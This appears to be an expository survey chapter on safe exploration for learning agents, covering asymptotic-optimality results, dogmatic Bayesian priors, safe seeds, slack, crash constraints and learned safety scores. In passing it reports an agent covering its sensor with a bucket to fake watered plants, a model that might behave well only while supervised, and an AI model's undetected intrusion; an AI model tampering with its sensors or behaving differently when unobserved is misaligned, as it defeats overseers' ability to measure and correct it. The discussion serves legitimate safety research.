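Even asymptotic optimality is a dangerous standard. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) warns that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore all the traps, in case one of them contains "hidden treasure". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to it.

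The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever. This assumption is called No Heaven. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly all of the future it cares about. Cohen and colleagues point out that designers could deliberately break the assumption by giving the agent near-maximal rewards forever and letting it recognize this. The agent could then stop exploring, but its policy would be more or less fixed.

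The core of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". It states that if a recognizable situation keeps coming up, the agent will carry out each computable course of action from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose that the agent presses a certain button exactly five times in its life, although it repeatedly gets the chance to press it again. A second environment is identical to the real one until the sixth press, after which all rewards are maximal forever. This environment is also computable, so by assumption the agent is asymptotically optimal in it. Until the sixth press, the two environments produce the same observations, so the agent behaves the same way in both and never makes that press. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays some distance below 1, whereas pressing the button in the second environment would have had a value of exactly 1. This gap recurs at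 every new opportunity, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption.

The same reasoning works for any number other than five. For a course of action that takes several steps, the proof goes by induction. The agent must take the first step infinitely often, so it must also take the first two infinitely often, and so on.

The theorem follows from the lemma in one more step. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible if there is a recognizable, recurring situation from which some computable course of action of fixed length would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. By the lemma, the agent carries out that course of action infinitely often. The chance that the event has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance that the event has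 happened is at least 63% after 100 attempts and at least 99% after 459.

An accessible event can fail to happen only if it stops being accessible. An agent therefore avoids destruction only if, after some point, it never again has a recognizable opportunity with even an ε chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. An agent acting in the physical world would lose most of what it can do if it could not reach any state in which it could come to harm. Cohen and colleagues draw a comparison with psychiatric hospitals, which recognize that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. "Incapacitated" would be an odd word for a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

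The proof works for any definition of destruction, whether that means all future rewards are zero or an informed human would say the agent looked destroyed. It also applies to events that don't concern the agent, such as a disaster for people nearby, which must either happen or become inaccessible.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker. The event happens, or opportunities for it stop coming up with any regular frequency.

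The theorem holds only in the limit, so it cannot be used to predict when, or whether, a particular system will try something dangerous. Leike notes that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to asymptotic optimality. An agent could therefore avoid every risk for a billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal, and a machine with a working life of ten years might never get to the dangerous experiments. The theorem matters because it rules out asymptotic optimality as a goal. Researchers already knew that algorithms designed for low regret fall into traps where there are any. Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality, a much weaker guarantee, has the same consequence, and they conclude that the field of safe exploration has to work out what it is trying to achieve.

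### Can a Bayesian agent stop in time?

As a child, one researcher wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. Most people would say he was right not to try, which raises the question of why an artificial agent should have to test such possibilities.

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it explores only when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. Hutter's AIXI is the idealized version, with a prior over all computable environments.

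Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. Suppose it tries that action at step 100 and gets 0. It is now 99% sure that the action will always give 0. One more try is worth at most about 0.46, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops trying the action for good and won't find out if its reward rises to 1 at step 150.

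This agent is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues write that, given their result, it seems reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Why not build Bayes-optimal agents, then?

Cohen replies that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nobody can say it will get the trade-off right. How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends on its prior.

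*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can retain the bias of its prior indefinitely. Leike's thesis describes one such prior, called the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy. It gives very high probability to environments in which the first departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result, the agent follows the policy forever, even if a better one exists, as long as the policy's true value is not too small. Because the agent never departs from the policy, it never sees evidence that doing so would not eliminate all future reward.

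A dogmatic agent can be harmful as well as overcautious, because the policy it sticks to can be any policy. If that policy is harmful, the agent keeps following it because it expects something worse if it stops. Leike also proves that, for an agent that looks only a finite number of steps ahead, every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one under some prior, so under some priors jumping off the roof is Bayes-optimal.

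I think the Bayesian objection refutes the claim that every rational agent must eventually destroy itself. But a Bayesian agent is only as safe as its prior. The child who stayed on the ground, for example, relied on already knowing a good deal about falling. The objection therefore doesn't show that safe exploration is possible without assumptions.

### Sources of safety information other than trial

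If trying an action is too dangerous, the agent's knowledge of whether the action is safe must come from another source. Plaut and colleagues sort earlier theoretical work by what it assumes to avoid the Heaven or Hell problem: that the agent has prior knowledge, that it can get outside help, or that every error is recoverable. Their own method also needs inference from similar cases, which should be listed separately because SafeOpt depends on it so heavily.

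Some researchers assume that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are unsafe, which leaves it nothing to learn about safety. Others give it only one policy or action known to be safe, as SafeOpt does with its seed. Liaw and Plaut note that many methods of this second kind make two further assumptions: no single violation can be worse than some fixed amount, and the safe policy meets the limit by a known margin. The agent can then try unknown actions with a small probability. If the margin is 1 unit and the worst violation is 10, exploring one time in eleven still keeps the average within the limit, but this approach doesn't protect against harm that has no upper bound.

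An agent can judge an action it has never taken by the results of similar actions. In SafeOpt, the Lipschitz constant and the kernel make this inference possible. Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that, without some way to carry knowledge from one state to similar ones, an agent cannot avoid catastrophe even if it can ask a mentor (a trusted supervisor) what to do. In a large world the agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so the mentor's answer would be nearly useless if it applied only to the situation in which it was given.

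A mentor can still tell the agent what to do in a situation unlike any it has met, which the agent has no safe way to discover for itself. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to a mentor. The engineers who added a rotation limit also gave outside help, but only after the drone had crashed.

Assuming recoverability limits the harm that ignorance can do, instead of reducing the ignorance. If the system resets after every trial, or if the agent can always get back to where it was, then no choice is permanent and the agent can try both actions. Leike proves that in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes, asymptotic optimality leads to sublinear regret, given suitable discounting of future rewards. Most learning theory relies on some version of this assumption, sometimes without stating it. Plaut and colleagues find it even in certain definitions of regret,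 which compare the agent with a better policy only from the agent's current state onwards. Under such a definition, a self-driving car that has just crashed has no regret if it then does as well as a crashed car can.

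## A starting point known to be safe

In SafeOpt, the safe seed is a set S₀ of settings, fixed before the first test, with f(x) ≥ h for every x in S₀ and every safety function f. A seed can fail because some of its settings fall below the threshold h, or because they all meet it but nobody has good grounds to believe so, in which case the first test is safe only by luck.

### Four kinds of seed

The smallest seed is a single setting, such as the pair of gains with which the drone flew poorly but stably. A test there gives the learner one value, from which it can estimate the values at nearby settings by assuming smoothness. If the seed is a region, the learner can also compare results within it to estimate in which directions safety rises or falls.

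An agent that acts in many situations needs more than this, because braking hard is safe on an empty road and dangerous in front of a lorry. Sridharan and Yoo require the initial actions to be safe in every context the learner might meet, and few real actions would qualify. A safe policy is easier to find, since it can prescribe different actions in different situations. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) assumes a known starting policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin. But "safe" means less here, because each constraint applies to the policy's expected total over a whole course of behaviour. The learner can infer that a slightly altered policy will also be acceptable on average, but not that any particular action is harmless.

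The last kind of seed is an action that does nothing. In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining earns zero in every situation, and the agent learns nothing about what acting would have earned. An agent with only this seed can stay safe forever without learning anything. Liaw and Plaut therefore also assume that a previously learned policy does well on one fully familiar input, which serves as a second seed from which all the learning starts.

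### What a larger seed buys

In the one-dial example, SafeOpt could not reach the best setting without a second seed on the far side of the gap. *BOATS* (2024), a study on controlling thermoacoustic systems, shows the same limit.

A larger seed can also help when all of it lies on the wrong side of the gap, if the safety function is simple. Suppose an engineer knows that the safety function for a dial is quadratic and that settings 0, 1 and 2 are safe. Tests there return 21, 12 and 5. The only quadratic that fits these values is x² − 10x + 21, which is negative between 3 and 7 and positive again beyond 7. The learner can therefore certify setting 8, where the value is 5, without testing anything in between. But the extrapolation magnifies errors. If each reading has an independent error of about 0.1, the error at 8 is about 6, so the learner must first repeat the three tests and average the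 readings at each setting.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm that first tests seed settings at random, for long enough to learn the safety function everywhere it needs to, and then chooses optimistically among the settings it can certify as safe. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That regret is measured against the best of all settings that clear the safety threshold by ε, including those outside the reachable safe set.

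In exchange, the seed must contain enough sufficiently different settings to pin down the safety function. A linear function of d parameters requires d settings, and a quadratic function of ten parameters requires 66. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, the number grows like (d + log(T/ε))ᵈ, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring a constant factor, 500 rounds with ε = 0.01 would require about 160 settings for two parameters and 15 trillion for ten, and an engineer who already knew that many safe settings would have little left to explore.

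In simulations by Amani and colleagues with 100 possible actions, their algorithm beat two relatives of SafeOpt when the seed was large but did poorly when it was small. *GoSafe* (2021) offers another way to reach safe settings separated from the seed by unsafe ones. It first learns the starting conditions from which certain backup policies can keep a robot safe, then searches the whole range of settings with those backups available. It can therefore try settings it doesn't yet know are safe, relying on a backup to rescue the robot if needed.

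### Slack

A seed that only just meets the limit is nearly useless, because any departure from it might exceed the limit. Slack is the known margin by which a baseline satisfies the constraint. If only the average has to stay within the limit, an agent with slack can take occasional risky actions, as in the earlier example of exploring one time in eleven.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) shows how to use the slack between the baseline's reward and a lower limit that every round has to meet. In each cautious round, the learner blends the baseline action with a random one, in proportions 1 − ρ and ρ. Suppose the baseline earns 10, the limit is 9, and the random action could earn as little as −10. The blend earns at least 10(1 − ρ) − 10ρ, which is at or above 9 if ρ is at most 5%. With a limit of 10 there would be no slack, so ρ would have to be zero. The method needs actions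 that can be blended, such as doses or motor currents, so it can't be used to choose between two operations.

A smaller safety margin also means slower learning. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025), the regret bound for a method with no violations contains the factor 1 + Δ/Γ, where Δ is how much worse the safe action performs than the best one and Γ is the safe action's safety margin. If Δ is 1, the factor is 3 for a margin of 0.5 and 101 for a margin of 0.01.

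The learner doesn't have to be told the margin in advance. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) points out that the learner can estimate it by taking the safe action repeatedly for a while. Sometimes people can also create a margin by loosening the safety limit, as the drone's designers did when they accepted flights slightly worse than the seed's. This isn't possible when people can't change the limit, such as the dose at which a drug becomes toxic.

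### What clean trials prove

The usual evidence that a seed is safe is that people have used it many times without an accident. Suppose 3,000 independent trials have all passed without an accident. If the failure rate is p per trial, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical reviewers the same calculation as a rule of thumb: after n patients with no adverse event, the upper limit on the event rate is 3/n.

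Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 trials would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. This is the upper end of what is consistent with the record, rather than a forecast. Someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would now put the chance at 25%. Lowering the upper end to 1% for the next 1,000 trials would require a clean record of about 300,000 trials.

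For most serious hazards nobody can collect that many trials, so the confidence has to come largely from elsewhere, such as a careful design process. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much prior confidence is needed. Their assessor has some prior confidence that a system contains no dangerous fault, and assumes the worst about everything else. To be 95% confident that a system with no mishaps so far will complete the same amount of operation again without one, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 82%. For a hundred times that amount, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 95%, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

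Their main example is driverless cars, where the number of vehicles also matters. With a prior confidence of 92%, one clean year supports about five more years if the fleet stays the same size. If the fleet has grown from nothing at a steady rate and keeps growing at that rate, one clean year supports only about 1.45 more, because a larger fleet does the same amount of driving in less time. The same applies to any learner copied onto many machines.

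The prior confidence may be misplaced. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) take a safety argument for a failure rate of one in a billion and suppose that it is 99% likely to be right. If it is wrong, the rate could be as high as one in a thousand. The chance that the next use fails could then be as high as about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. A second, independent reason to think that the system is tolerably safe if the first argument fails would help, but proving an even lower rate by the same argument would not.

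### When later conditions differ

The 3/n rule assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones and that the trials are independent. Independence is approximate at best for successive decisions by a car's safety monitor, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). If the 3,000 trials took place on 30 days and the danger depends entirely on the day's weather, the record amounts to 30 trials and the upper limit is about 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials were at night, the limit for night-time use is 5%.

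*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much an old record is worth in a new setting. Its example is a driverless car that has operated through a winter and will now operate in summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Given that belief, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The winter record counts only because of the assessor's confidence, so it would be of little use for a move into conditions that might be worse. Software engineers have a similar problem when they test in a staging environment, a copy of the live system.

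Exploration changes the conditions too, since a clean record for the seed is, on its own, evidence only about the seed.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Every agent can start by doing nothing, but that isn't always a safe seed. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a cleaning robot can usually just stop, but a car on a highway would probably crash if its agent did nothing. Doing nothing from the start can also fail if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving. The paper calls the design of safe defaults for continuous control an open problem.

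Whether an action is safe can change during a task. A robotic surgical assistant can safely stop before the first incision. Once it is holding a clamp on an artery, letting go could kill the patient, and holding still is safe only for a limited time. "Do nothing" could mean either letting go or holding still. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also notes that inaction can be defined in several ways, one of which is following a baseline policy.

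An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its safe seed has to be a policy for flying to a suitable runway and landing. That policy requires skill, working controls and enough fuel, so it may not stay available for the whole flight. Before each action, an agent that explores in the air has to make sure that it will still be able to land safely afterwards. A safe seed at the start of a task is therefore not enough for a general agent, because its own actions may make the seed unusable.

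Harm that builds up unseen is worse, because the current policy looks safe. Suppose a plant runs a pipe at a temperature that slowly corrodes it, and no sensor measures the thickness of the wall. Each daily trial ends without recorded harm until the pipe bursts. The 3/n rule does not apply, because each trial wears the pipe down and makes the next one riskier. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find no recorded harm to ask how thorough the detection was and how long the study followed its patients. A cautious learner that returned to the old temperature whenever it was unsure would add to the damage.

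### Existing practice as a seed

Since inaction often fails, a more promising starting point for a capable agent is what people, or an already trained model, do now. People have already tested their practices, which cover many situations, including how to stop an operation or land an aircraft. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always hands control to a human.

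An agent can also learn from data produced by a safe policy. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use such data to calculate how far an untested policy may depart from the safe one without exceeding the user's chosen risk level. Their method does not assume the right kind of statistical model, but it does require the loss to be bounded.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their seed is a trained model that meets every harmlessness threshold with some margin, and each update may use up at most half of the margin that remains. In their test they adjusted eight parameters of a small model and used other models in place of human judges. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and the estimated safety margin stayed positive for every policy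 they tried. A rival method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its successive policies had a negative margin. This is good evidence that a familiar model can serve as a seed when the safety limit applies to an average over prompts, but a policy that stays within such a limit can still give a disastrous answer to a single prompt.

One objection is that current practice may leave no margin for exploration. If the standard is "no worse than a human driver", human driving meets it exactly, so the agent can explore only if somebody agrees to accept slightly worse driving. Human practice isn't harmless either. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet that matched them would cause about ten deaths over a billion miles.

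The more serious objection is that familiar behaviour may be safe only in familiar conditions. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training the agent collected the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. More trials on the original levels would not have revealed the problem, because running to the coin there also meant running to the wall. Plaut adds that a model might behave well only while people are supervising it. Every trial in its record would then have been supervised, so the 3/n rule would put no limit on its failure rate when unsupervised.

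I think existing behaviour is a reasonable starting point for an agent that stays close to the conditions in which people have observed it, if the limit is on average harm and leaves some room for exploration. A general agent will leave those conditions, and we then need grounds other than its record for believing that the starting point is safe.

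## A safety function that can be measured

After the safe seed, everything SafeOpt learns about safety comes from the readings that its tests return. These readings protect people or equipment only if four things are true:

- Somebody has named the hazard.
- Somebody has turned it into a number with a threshold.
- The number arrives after each test.
- The number approaches the threshold before any harm occurs.

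A drone's rotation speed meets all four demands, but many other hazards fail at least one. The wall of the corroding pipe has a thickness in millimetres, but nobody can know it without a sensor. A hospital can record every death promptly, but a death comes too late to be a warning. Loss of public trust is easy to name but has no agreed unit. Even rotation speed was a hazard nobody had listed before the drone crash of 2016.

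### Many hazards, and one missing from the list

In principle, safe Bayesian optimization can handle many hazards at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the safety conditions as g₁(x) ≥ 0, …, g_q(x) ≥ 0. Each test returns q + 1 readings, one for performance and one for each condition. They then define a single function h(x, i), which gives the performance when i is 0 and the i-th safety function otherwise. Because i is treated as an extra input, one Gaussian process can model all of these functions, and the proofs for SafeOpt carry over. The kernel can also encode a belief that two quantities, such as motor current and motor temperature, rise and fall together, so that a reading of one improves the estimate of the other.

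Covering many safety functions at once requires only slightly wider confidence intervals. One simple way to keep the total failure probability at δ is to allow each of the q functions a failure probability of δ/q. This changes log(1/δ) to log(q/δ) under the square root in the formula for the confidence multiplier β. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 10, going from one safety function to 224 (the number of signals at the proton accelerator) makes the square root only 16% larger. The engineers there merged their signals to save computing time, though the theory would have allowed them to keep the signals separate.

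The theorem covers only the listed conditions, so it gives no protection against a hazard that nobody listed. If motor temperature is not on the list, a run can satisfy every listed condition and still burn out the motor. More tests don't help, because none of them measures temperature.

If a hazard missing from the safety function grows with performance, the optimizer's search for high performance moves it towards the hazard, and it certifies each step as safe. People often accept lower performance because going further would be dangerous. For example, faster flight needs more aggressive gains, and a hotter reactor may produce more.

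Specialists can usually write a good list of hazards for one machine, but the designers of a general agent can't go through an unknown environment part by part. They could add a catch-all entry such as "anything a person would object to". That covers every hazard, but it doesn't specify how to turn the objection into a number or how to get that number before the harm occurs.

### A reading or only a crash

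Some experiments show only whether the system crashed. A successful test then shows that f(x) is at or above the threshold h, but not by how much, so the best available lower bound ℓ(x) is h itself. With that bound, SafeOpt's certification rule, ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, holds only when the distance d is zero. In the one-dial example, a lower bound of 1.5 at setting 2 certified every setting up to 3.5. The result "no crash" would have certified only setting 2, and a learner with only such results would have to go past the edge at 4.8 to find it.

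Roboticists call limits of this kind crash constraints. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) studies a mixed case, in which a successful test returns a reading and a failed one shows only that it failed. In the experiment, a four-legged robot was learning to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more current, and above some unknown total the voltage drops, the motors shut down and the robot lands badly. The model treats each failure as evidence that the current would have been above the limit by an unknown amount. It also estimates the limit from the same data.

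The robot made 50 jumps while the algorithm tuned four controller gains. Ten jumps failed, all in one corner of the search range where some of the gains were high. The best jump reached 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after manual tuning, and drew about 104 amperes. The model estimated the previously unknown limit at about 112 amperes, and the researchers suggest storing this value for later safety mechanisms on the robot. A series of crashes can therefore reveal an unknown safety threshold, provided the robot survives them.

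Marco and colleagues restrict their method to failures that are "undesired but not catastrophic", and their simulations show why. On a two-dimensional test problem, about 79% of the method's tests were safe, or around 21 crashes in a run of 100. SafeOpt had no unsafe tests on the same problem, but it was given the threshold and a measurement from every test. It also never left the safe region where it started, because that region was surrounded by unsafe ones.

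A person's judgments can replace numerical measurements entirely. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) has a person watch two trials, pick the better one, and flag any trial that counts as a crash. The method, CrashPBO, then adds artificial comparisons in which every crashed trial loses to every successful one. This lowers the model's estimates around the crash, so the search tends to avoid that region. In simulations, the share of trials that crashed fell from 30% to 11%. On a real pendulum that had to swing itself upright, CrashPBO failed in 4 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for the same method without crash reports and 9 for random search.

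The person watching the pendulum also flagged four swing-ups that succeeded but looked too violent, though nobody had written a formula for "too violent". A human observer can therefore catch some hazards that were missing from the list, but only after the trial. CrashPBO offers no safety guarantee, and Menn and colleagues define a crash as something the system can recover from.

SafeOpt, which relies on numerical safety measurements, did less well in their comparison than one might expect. Given the correct model settings, it crashed rarely but performed no better than random search. On standard test functions, where the researchers had to choose those settings by rule of thumb, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. A safety measurement after every test is of limited use if the learner draws the wrong conclusions from it about neighbouring settings.

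### Seeing the outcome and not the risk

Even a complete record of crashes gives little information about the risk of a rare catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define an agent's payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe then. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. They assume that the agent never observes a payoff, because in the real world we can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was.

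Suppose one course of action has a catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 per step and another has a risk of 1 in 100,000. A run of 100 steps without a catastrophe is only 1.1 times as likely under the safer course, since the riskier one would also produce it about 90% of the time. Yet over 10,000 steps, the safer course has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the riskier one has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

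Close calls can help measure safety. A car that records its smallest distance to any pedestrian gets a reading from every drive, including the vast majority in which it hits nobody. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that close calls may be detectable in some cases, but they consider it unrealistic to observe the exact probability of catastrophe. Close calls are also informative only about catastrophes that share their causes. A count of near-collisions shows how well a car judges distances, but it wouldn't reveal a software fault that disables the brakes on a particular date.

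Earlier theoretical guarantees often assume that the agent can observe safety costs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell name two algorithms that provably satisfy safety constraints unknown at the start, but both need these observations, a safe policy with slack, and regular resets. Their own approach lets the agent ask a mentor instead of observing the costs.

### What the island task gives away

An early test of safe exploration, one of the tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), shows how useful a good safety signal is. A robot on a small island of square cells has to reach a goal without touching the water, which would break it. At every step, the environment tells the robot its distance to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. The robot should keep that distance above zero, even while it is learning.

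This signal meets all four demands. The designers named the hazard and measured the robot's distance from it in cells. The robot receives this distance at every step, and the distance shrinks before the robot reaches the water. The signal also has a known Lipschitz constant, since one move changes the distance by at most 1. A robot three cells from the water can therefore take any two moves without entering it. At a distance of 1, it can go back to the cell it came from. A robot that starts at least two cells from the water could follow these rules from its first step and never fall in, without any learning.

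Both standard learning algorithms in the 2017 experiments solved the task, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. They had no way to handle a constraint, so they did not use the signal. Researchers still use the island, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it among its tasks for agents built on language models.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained the same learning algorithm with and without the distance reading. They used four versions of the island so that the agent could not memorize a route. The agent with the reading learned that cells next to the water were bad and cells three steps away were good, and it settled on the best route. Without the reading, the agent's early accidents led it to rate every cell as bad. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start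 until time ran out, and it didn't reach the goal consistently.

Because the agent had no warning signal, it could find out about the water only by falling in, and it then became too cautious to do the task.

### Safety signals learned from people or from failures

Outside a gridworld, there is rarely a ready-made distance to harm, so researchers try to learn a substitute.

Human demonstrations are one source of safety constraints. If a driver passes up a short cut that would have saved ten minutes, something probably makes it unacceptable, and a learner can infer a constraint. But the driver may not have known about the short cut. And if a route is slow as well as dangerous, a learner can't infer the danger from the driver avoiding it, because nobody would have taken it anyway. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions a more modest use of demonstrations, which is to keep the agent close to the states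 they cover. The agent then doesn't need to work out why the human made each choice, but it has little room to explore.

People can also judge outcomes, as in CrashPBO, or judge descriptions of outcomes that haven't happened yet. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests that asking about hypothetical situations could be crucial to learning what people want. This is useful for safety because people answer before the test is run. But their answers are only as good as the description. If it doesn't say that a chemical is toxic, someone who doesn't already know will approve a plan to release it.

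A third source is the agent's own failures. Several methods train a safety critic, a model that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure, and block any action whose estimate is too high. Mani and colleagues train a related model that predicts how many steps separate the agent from an unsafe state. After each episode, the program labels each state the agent visited with the number of actions between it and the failure. If there was no failure, every state gets the maximum label. The model learns from these labels to assign a probability to each number of steps, and the agent receives these probabilities as an extra input, much like the distance to the water.

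This improved both safety and learning speed on four simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs. A model learned on one task also gave the agent a useful start on another, so it didn't have to repeat all its mistakes. But the agent needs failures to label. In one task, a robotic hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, and an established constrained-learning baseline dropped it about 6,700 times during training. That is acceptable for a simulated pen. When even one failure would be unacceptable, there are no examples to learn from unless a simulator already includes the hazard, which means someone has already identified it.

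The labels are also less reliable than they look, because a state gets the maximum label even if the agent avoided harm there only by luck. For example, if a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets no one, the outcome would be recorded as evidence that blind bends are safe.

### Searching under a learned score

A learned safety score can be accurate on average and still fail when an agent searches for high reward among the actions it approves. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions. Of these, 900 are safe and have rewards between 0 and 1, and 100 are unsafe and have rewards between 1 and 2, because cutting corners increases reward. The score approves 99% of the safe actions and 2% of the unsafe ones. On average, that is 891 safe actions and 2 unsafe ones, so a random approved action is unsafe about 0.2% of the time.

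The agent picks the approved action with the highest reward, which is an unsafe one whenever the score has approved any. If the score's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one unsafe action is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the agent can think of ten times as many actions, with the same proportion unsafe, the chance is practically 100%. A more capable agent considers more options, so the same score protects less well against it.

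The problem depends on unsafe actions having high rewards. If they had the lowest rewards, the search would avoid them without a safety score. But people mostly impose safety limits where there is something to gain from breaking them.

An agent can also act on the sensor. In another task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. The signal in that task is a reward, but a safety function computed from the same observations would have failed in the same way, because it would have counted dry plants as watered.

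SafeOpt avoids the first of these failures as long as its assumptions hold. Its confidence band has to contain the true function at every setting at once, so the search cannot find a setting where the band is wrong. 99% average accuracy is a much weaker property, and nobody can prove the stronger one for a typical neural network.

One defense of learned scores is that the agent can search less hard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes a 2017 result by Everitt and others that choosing at random among good-enough options greatly reduces the damage when the signal is wrong in only a small fraction of states. In the example above, an agent that chose at random from the tenth of approved actions with the highest reward would pick an unsafe one about 2.2% of the time instead of 87%, and this rate would stay the same if the number of actions grew tenfold. But an agent that made 100 such choices would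 still have about a 90% chance of taking at least one unsafe action.

Another reply is to give the agent several independent sources of information about the same state. Everitt and others show that this lets the agent detect and discard some corrupted observations. The bucket affects what the agent sees, but it wouldn't affect a neighbour's report on the plants. A third proposal, from Hadfield-Menell and others, treats the stated objective as evidence about what the designers wanted and has the agent act cautiously where that evidence is ambiguous.

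Developers can also retrain the score on the errors the search finds. This may work well in a simulator, since each round removes the errors that yield the most reward. On a live system, it works only if somebody notices the error and its first occurrence is survivable.

### Harm that arrives late or in small pieces

A safe optimizer can stay safe when readings arrive late, provided it certifies new settings only from readings that have arrived. The theorem's logic is unaffected, but the run takes longer. With a six-month wait after each of 100 tests, it would take 50 years. The absence of bad news may mean only that nobody has found the problem, so counting it as a good reading to avoid the wait is risky, however tempting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an intrusion by one of the company's models in January 2026 that the company identified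 in August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts.

Measurements of diffuse harm arrive on time, but noise hides the effect. Suppose a change to a food additive raises the yearly rate of some illness from 100 to 101 cases per 100,000 people. In a population of a million, that means 1,010 cases instead of 1,000, but chance alone moves the total up or down by about 32. Even if the normal rate were known exactly, the additive would have to stay in use for about 40 years, causing ten extra cases a year, before the excess reached two standard deviations.

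A limit on each test doesn't cap the total, either. If the limit allows one kilogram of pollutant per test, a thousand tests can release a tonne even though each one counts as safe. Engineers could make the running total the safety function. But the safety of a setting would then depend on what earlier tests had released, and SafeOpt assumes that safety depends only on the setting.

### How far developers can measure misalignment

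A safety function would be extremely valuable for misalignment, a hazard that developers of advanced AI systems have named. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models is low. It grades its main claims in words, for example rating severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low".

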